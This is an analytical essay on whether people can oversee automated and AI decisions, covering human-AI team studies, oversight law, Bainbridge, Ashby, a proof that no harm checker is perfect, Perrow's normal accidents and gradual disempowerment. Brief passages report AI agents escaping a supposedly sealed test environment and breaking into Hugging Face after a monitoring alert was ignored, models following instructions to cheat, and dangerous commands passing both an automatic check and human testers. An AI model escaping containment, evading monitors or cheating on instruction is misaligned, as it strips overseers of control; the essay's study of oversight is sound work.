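A positive *g* means that people and AI together did better. Compared with people alone, *g* was 0.64, a fairly large improvement. Compared with whichever of the two did better alone, it was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On average, then, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone.

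The result depended heavily on which was better to begin with. When people did better alone than the AI, combining them improved on both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI did better alone, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers in the sample found both effects using the same screen design and the same kind of participants:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
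|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the hotel task, people spoiled four more of every 100 AI answers than they corrected, while in the bird task they corrected 17 more than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

This is a problem for the oversight laws, because agencies usually buy software that they expect to outperform their staff. The laws also mostly concern choices between fixed options, such as whether to grant a loan. On such decisions, people and software together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). They did slightly better on creative tasks, though that gain could be due to chance.

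However, the right comparison depends on the alternative to having a person and AI work together. If a court will never let software decide alone, judges need to know whether the software helps them, and people with AI usually did better than people without it. The experiments also measured average performance, while the law is often more concerned with rare disasters, which a reviewer might prevent even while lowering the average.

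The average may not describe any particular office well, because the results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, and the participants ranged from doctors to students and online workers. In more than 95% of the combinations, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work into parts in advance, too few to show whether that works better.

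Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the research for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By 26 October 2026, the update covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People did better with AI than alone (*g* = 0.53), but people and AI together again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. People also gained more from AI that gave explanations, which is more hopeful than Green's evidence, although the experiments may have differed in other ways too.

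Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the estimate of −0.35 comes from less than a tenth of the data. The agents could have missed or misread studies, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. The researchers also left out work that had not passed peer review, so many of the experiments probably used models that companies have since replaced. Still, it is striking that the same pattern appeared with such different technology.

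### Why a human decision might still matter

Supporters of oversight laws can accept these results and still want a person to decide. A driver who loses her income may want someone to listen to her, even if the software is right about 99% of other drivers. Green agrees that some decisions require a person to consider individual circumstances, and he cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

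She may also want to contest the decision. Crick, a British government adviser writing in a personal capacity, points out that she can do this only if she knows AI played a part, understands why it affected her and has somewhere to take her challenge. A person then has to take responsibility for the answer, because software can't.

These are good reasons for human involvement, but not for the kind the Amsterdam court found. An employee in another country who never contacts the driver does little for her dignity and gives her no chance to reply. Being heard also has limited value. If human reviewers closed more honest drivers' accounts than the software would have, most drivers would probably prefer that the software decide and a person hear their appeals.

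Green warns that a right of appeal is a weak protection by itself, because it helps only after the harm is done and many people don't know how to use it. An organisation could partly address this by contacting people before a decision takes effect, as Uber did with the driver it interviewed. That would be slow for millions of small decisions, but feasible before permanently closing an account.

### Testing and staffing oversight

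Another reply to Green is that many organisations have hardly tried proper oversight. Green accepts that research could improve it, for example by having people record their own view before they see the software's. But he doubts that training can remove automation bias, and he argues that even perfect reviewers would not make an unjust tool acceptable.

Hennis suggests asking whether a reviewer has the time, training and standing to disagree in front of a manager who doesn't want to hear it. Employers can make such disagreement harder. McClune describes companies that dismissed experienced staff to pay for AI, then hired them back as contractors to supervise it, often at higher rates. A company that bought software to save on staff may not want to spend the savings on careful review.

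Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that overseers also need other people, because professionals learn to judge a system by talking to colleagues, its developers and the people it affects. A high confidence score may make them less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion. If she is right, training each overseer separately will not be enough. However, her argument is theoretical, and she does not test whether more discussion leads to better overrides.

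The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar view of weak oversight in September 2026. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, as quoted by Crick, found that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee thought a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the software's output. Crick adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in time.

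The committee also recommended a risk-based AI law, an independent oversight body and official approval before anyone uses a high-risk system. Prior approval is close to what Green wants, if the regulator tests the software together with the people who will use it. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline to respond has passed without any commitments.

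## Does growing complexity take control away from operators?

Oversight laws rely on someone having the competence and authority to judge what a machine is doing and stop it. Many people expect this to become impossible as systems grow more complex. Complexity can mean several things, which threaten control in different ways.

A large neural network is complex because nobody can read its billions of numbers and see why it gave an answer, so an operator may not know when to override it. A nuclear plant is complex because its many parts affect one another within seconds, so an operator may find out too late that she needs to override it. An organisation can also depend on a system so heavily that it can't work without it, even if engineers understand every line of the code. An operator there may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to switch the system off.

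### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the more advanced a control system is, the more its human operator may matter. She was writing mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which are often the hardest.

The operator usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill than normal, but skills fade without use. A practised operator brings a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while one who is out of practice overshoots and then can't easily tell whether the gauge is swinging because of a fault in the plant or because of her own adjustments.

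An operator who takes control from an automated system also needs to know what the plant has been doing. Before automation, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. Someone responding to a sudden alarm hasn't had that preparation.

Watching a machine that rarely fails is hard too. Bainbridge cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't effectively watch for rare events for more than about half an hour. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

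Bainbridge's argument about checking decisions applies most directly to models that nobody can interpret. Companies install computers because computers decide faster than people and take more factors into account. The operator therefore can't check each decision as it happens, only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it may not be good enough to assess the result either. She concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

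Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding it, so Bainbridge's word "impossible" is too strong as a general rule. A radiologist, for example, can quickly inspect a spot that software has marked on a scan. Bainbridge's argument is more convincing where checking would mean redoing the work, or where nobody learns the right answer for years.

She also suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The computer could work by methods and at a speed that they can follow, even if this is less efficient. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. She thought a plant should not be built if a failure would unfold within seconds and have unacceptable consequences, and nobody can build a reliable automatic response.

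Training operators may cost more as a machine becomes more reliable, because they get less practice with real faults. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of her time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next operators would never learn those skills. Allegheny County may face a similar problem when the screeners who once worked without its tool retire.

But she also cites a preliminary 1979 study in which operators of more complex processes tended to have less stress and better health, as did those with coherent information and more control. Stress was higher where processes moved fast and operators often had to do things they couldn't do directly from the controls. These were only correlations, but they suggest that speed and poor controls may matter more than complexity.

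### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The cybernetician W. Ross Ashby gave a mathematical reason why an operator might be unable to cope. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), he considers anything that tries to keep an outcome steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or a pilot. He describes a game in which one player chooses a disturbance and the other then chooses a response. The table gives the outcome:

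| | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbance 1 | b | a | c |
| Disturbance 2 | a | c | b |
| Disturbance 3 | c | b | a |

If the second player wants outcome *a*, she can always get it by answering disturbance 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If she loses response γ, she can no longer get *a* after disturbance 3.

No column in this table contains the same outcome twice. In any such table, each response produces a given outcome for only one disturbance. With *c* responses, she can therefore bring at most *c* disturbances to the same outcome. If there are *r* disturbances, she can't reduce the number of different outcomes below

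*r*/*c*

Suppose a machine can go wrong in 1,000 ways and its operator has ten possible responses. Under Ashby's condition, at least 100 outcomes will occur, and many of them may be unacceptable. As developers add abilities to the machine, it can go wrong in more ways, while the operator may still have the same ten responses.

This is the law of requisite variety, a theorem about tables, so no invention can overturn it. But it holds only if different disturbances always lead to different outcomes when the response is fixed, and Ashby knew that this often isn't true. A tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of bites and blows without responding differently to each. If each response can give the same outcome for up to *k* disturbances, the minimum falls to *r*/(*kc*). *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poison with only two actions,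 moving at random more often or less often.

A stop button can work like the shell. If it halts the machine safely in all 1,000 faults, the operator needs only that one response. The law is a serious problem where stopping isn't safe. An airliner can't stop in mid-air, and a Patriot crew that refused every shot would have let missiles through. So an operator's control depends less on how much the machine can do than on whether some simple response is safe whatever has gone wrong.

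### A proof that no checker can be perfect

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021) that no program can check every other program correctly, so people can't always rely on one to check a program they can't read. The paper is about superintelligence, a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human.

The proof uses the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If one could, a programmer could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

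The proof then goes as follows:

1. Suppose someone has a perfect harm checker. For any program and input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* that only calculates and can't hurt anyone by itself.
3. Write a new program that runs *T* and, when *T* has finished, does something harmful, such as launching a missile.
4. The new program does harm if *T* finishes, and does no harm if *T* runs forever.
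5. Give the new program to the checker. Its answer reveals whether *T* finishes, so the checker would solve the halting problem for every *T*. Nothing can do that, so the perfect checker can't exist.

A related result, Rice's theorem, extends this to any property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people might not even be able to tell whether a machine was superintelligent.

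The proof doesn't depend on *T* being intelligent or large. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a theoretical machine with five working states and a ten-entry rule table that takes 47,176,870 steps to finish. The limit has applied to general-purpose computers from the beginning, so it can't show that people lose control as machines become more complex. The researchers note that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident in practice that these programs won't start a nuclear war. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence, but acknowledge that computability theory can't settle this.

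### What the proof leaves possible

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is otherwise pessimistic about control, points out that the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. Engineers don't need a method that works for every possible program if they can prove that one design is safe. Formal verification does this for restricted kinds of software, including some used to schedule trains.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such methods wouldn't work on a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the whole world as input. That is a good reason not to expect a proof about the entire system, but engineers could still verify a small part that limits what the rest can do. For example, even if they can never prove that a language model won't output a dangerous command, they might prove that a short program between the model and the computer only passes on commands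 from an approved list.

A checker can also be useful if it is allowed to reject harmless programs. Suppose it runs each program for an hour in a sealed simulation and approves only those that finish without doing harm. It would reject *T*, either because *T* launched the simulated missile or because *T* was still running after an hour. If the simulation is accurate, the checker never approves a harmful program, but it also rejects every harmless one that needs more than an hour.

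This caution causes false alarms, and people who get too many of them may switch the checker off. An accurate simulation is also hard to build for a machine that deals with people. These are serious problems, but they arise because the world is hard to predict, not because of the halting problem.

Limits on what a machine can access may be more practical. The harmful program in the proof can't launch the missile if it has no connection to one, whatever result the checker gives. Alfonseca and colleagues correctly object that isolating a superintelligence completely would mean giving up its benefits. Partial limits can still reduce the possible damage, but only if they hold, and OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to be sealed.

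### Perrow's normal accidents

People can lose control of machinery even when every part is easy to understand. In 1979, more than half of a reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the accident to develop a theory about such systems. His later summary, *Accidents, Normal*, attributes the accident to four failures. Three of them had happened before, and operators could easily have handled any of the four separately.

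A valve had failed and the reactor was losing cooling water, but the operators were confused because pressure was rising in one part of the system while it fell in the core. They were afraid of overfilling the part they were watching, so they cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do, which made things worse. Someone who had just arrived worked out part of the problem about two hours into the accident, which may have saved the rest of the core.

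Perrow calls this a normal accident because he thinks some systems are bound to have such accidents, even if rarely. The parts of these systems can affect each other in ways nobody planned for, which he calls interactive complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble in one part spreads quickly and there is little slack to absorb it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, someone can postpone the class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. If it fails, people may be unable to stop the flood, but they will understand what has happened.

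Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, argues that operators cannot understand such accidents while they are happening, so what they do is often irrelevant. Extra safeguards may not help, because each one adds parts that can interact. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

It is also hard to decide who should have the power to override. Tight coupling requires someone at the centre to act quickly for the whole system, but in a complex system the people closest to the equipment may be the only ones who can see what is going wrong. Perrow found no good way to give both control. The futures exchange's automatic pause in the flash crash partly avoided this problem by loosening the coupling for five seconds.

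Warnings don't necessarily help either. In September 1977, operators at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, had also cut back the emergency water after a valve failed. That reactor was running at about 9% of capacity, so they had time to find the fault before it damaged the core. An engineer at the manufacturer wrote a memo recommending that every plant with the equipment be told, but the company sent it out only after Three Mile Island. Perrow doesn't think anyone there was unusually careless. Power companies were sending the regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year, and the important ones were obvious only afterwards.

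In his later account, he concedes that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become simpler or looser. Jet engines, for example, are less complex than piston engines. He also concedes that the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* were not normal accidents in his sense, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes. If he excludes the most famous disasters of the period from his own theory, complexity can't be the usual reason that dangerous technology fails.

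### Organisations that run dangerous systems safely

People control many things that they don't fully understand. They rely on tests, limits and a way to stop. No single person understands every part of an airliner, yet flying is very safe. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they could watch what it did, limit the dose and stop giving it.

Researchers on high-reliability organisations argue that people can manage even very dangerous systems. They studied US air traffic control, aircraft carriers, electricity grids and firefighting teams, which had few serious accidents relative to how often one could have happened. They credited shared safety goals, constant training, learning from near misses, backup equipment and a culture that lets staff on the spot act within common rules.

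Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept that some of these habits are desirable but doubt that they explain the safety record. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling between its parts. They divided the sky into sectors, limited how these interact and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert flights in bad weather. Researchers who studied high reliability organisations wrote that people in them knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing". People did not know the space shuttle that well, and it flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved problems. Nor do they know large neural networks that well.

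The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories using accidents and near misses involving US nuclear weapons. According to *Accidents, Normal*, he found the high-reliability theory inadequate. Military units sometimes failed to learn from accidents because learning conflicted with their own interests.

Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because he considers only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Designers can instead remove a hazard, separate the parts or reduce the consequences of a failure. They can provide lifeboats, for example, without predicting every way a ship could sink. Simpler designs can usually do the same basic job, although they may cost more or run more slowly.

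This seems the best answer to Perrow. It also means that complexity is partly a choice, though operators rarely make that choice. The Lion Air crew, for example, could not have added a second sensor to MCAS. A company that wants its staff to keep control may have to accept a slower or less capable system, and its competitors may not do the same.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that competition of this kind could make humanity lose control without any machine rebelling or suddenly becoming much more capable. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers.

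If AI does most of this work, institutions lose a reason to care what people want. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies has less need for a productive, educated population. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse an order, while machines that replaced them might not. Köbis and colleagues saw this on a small scale in their delegation experiments, where people refused instructions to cheat much more often than language models did.

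Managers might see the danger of losing control to AI and still be unable to prevent it, because companies that insist on strict human oversight could lose business to those that don't. AI would also work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, so checking it might require more AI.

People who lose influence over one institution can't easily make up for it through another. If they lost their wages and the state supported them with money from AI companies, they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence and possibly extinction. They also think no one has a plausible plan to prevent it.

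On this view, people in general could lose influence over what companies and governments do even if every override button worked perfectly and each AI system did what its operator asked. An operator might also be free to stop a system but never do so, because stopping it would halt the payroll or the power supply.

The steps in Kulveit and colleagues' argument are conditional, and they don't measure how far any of them has happened. Their oil comparison is inconclusive, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that progress in AI will continue without interruption. A long delay could give people time to adapt.

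Some evidence supports the concern about competitive pressure. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a smaller share of code changes after managers asked for twice the output. But institutions sometimes withdraw systems they already use. Poland scrapped its program for sorting unemployed people after a court ruling, and OpenAI paused some training despite intense competition. Neither had reached the point that Kulveit and colleagues fear, where an institution can no longer work without AI, so these cases don't show what would happen at that point.

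### Can AI help people check AI?

If machines can summarise, test and criticise each other's work, a person might supervise far more work than she could read herself. Some recent evidence is encouraging. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. Anthropic's automatic check blocked most of the dangerous commands that its human testers approved.

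But two layers of review protect less than they seem to if both miss the same things. Anthropic's published totals suggest that this happened. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the check also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it let through. If the misses had been unrelated, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check, but they caught six. Some commands probably got past both because they appeared harmless, and human review is most needed for the commands that the check misses.

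Someone also has to act on what the automatic reviewer finds. Better tools can give people more information, but they can't make up for a bad decision about when to stop. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alert two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and staff decided to let the test continue.

Interpretability research tries instead to work out what happens inside a model. It could expose faults like that of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. But a convincing but wrong explanation may be worse for an operator than none, and experiments reviewed by Green and by Vaccaro and colleagues have produced conflicting results on whether explanations help.

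The difference may depend on whether people can check what they are shown. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, the model's wrong verdicts misled fact-checkers, but the evidence it had gathered did no harm on its own. None of these studies gave operators a tool that reads a model's inner workings, so they are weak evidence of how much such tools would help.

AI review can probably extend what people can supervise, especially when it points to something they can verify. It can't give the perfect guarantee that Alfonseca and colleagues ruled out, and it may weaken the skills that Bainbridge thought operators would need when it fails.

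### Simple scores go wrong too

People already override simple tools badly, which is a problem for the argument that complexity takes away control. The bail score in Angelova and colleagues' study only added up points, but most judges did worse than the algorithm would have. Most of the drug alerts that doctors dismiss follow fixed rules. Skitka's students followed a simple prompt that was wrong, even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

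These failures must have had causes other than complexity. The judges gave weight to facts that predicted little, the doctors saw too many false alarms, and the students were busy with other tasks. Replacing a model that people can't interpret with a simple formula would not fix these problems.

A complicated tool can also work well. The software in the Swedish breast screening trial was far more complicated than any bail score, yet it helped radiologists. They could look at the image themselves without understanding how the software worked.

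Complexity may still make operators more likely to lose control, even if they lose control of some simple systems and keep control of many complex ones. Simple tools may also be safer because outsiders can find their faults. De-Arteaga and colleagues were able to recalculate Allegheny's scores and see which ones were wrong. Finding errors would be much harder with an agent that had taken hundreds of steps and left a misleading summary.

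The opposing case has a similar gap. Tests, limits and shutdown are good ways to control a machine that nobody understands, but they depend on someone having thought of the right danger beforehand, which is harder when a system can do more things. The flash crash, MCAS and the Hugging Face break-in each involved a system that had passed its tests, had a limit that failed, or was left running when people should have stopped it.

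### How to find out whether complexity is to blame

Comparing simple and complex tools already in use would not settle whether complexity itself takes control away from operators. Complex models are often more accurate, so their errors are rarer, and people find rare errors harder to catch. Operators might do worse with a complex model for that reason alone.

A fair experiment would give two groups of operators the same recommendations on the same cases, including the same planted errors. One group would see the short formula that produced the recommendations. The other would know only that they came from a neural network trained to match the formula. Half of each group would have plenty of time and half would have to hurry. Researchers would measure the share of wrong recommendations that people overrode (*d* in the accuracy formula) and the share of right recommendations that they overrode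 (*f*).

Suppose people with plenty of time caught 50% of the errors when they could read the formula and 30% when they couldn't, while rejecting equally few correct recommendations. That would be good evidence that an unreadable formula makes errors harder to catch. If both groups caught 50% with plenty of time and 20% in a hurry, the problem would be lack of time. A readable formula might even make people worse at catching errors if they spent their time studying it instead of the case.

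Testing Perrow's theory would require changing the connections between parts while keeping the parts the same. Researchers could run a simulated plant with and without short delays that stop a fault from spreading, then add more interacting parts to each version. If Perrow is right, the extra parts should do much more harm in the version without delays.

Real accidents are weaker evidence because investigators mostly study the plants that had one. *Accidents, Normal* points out that investigators may blame two conditions they find at those plants without checking whether other plants had the same conditions and no accident. A useful study would have to include those other plants.

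Dependence on a system is easier to test, at least in principle. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. These figures would measure how much control people have handed over, but not whether they could take it back. An organisation could test that by switching the system off at randomly chosen offices for a day each year and measuring how much work the staff still managed. If the amount fell every year although staffing and training stayed the same, the organisation would be losing its ability to work without the system. The organisation could also run a drill in which it planted a serious fault in a safe copy of the system and saw whether managers were willing to stop it.
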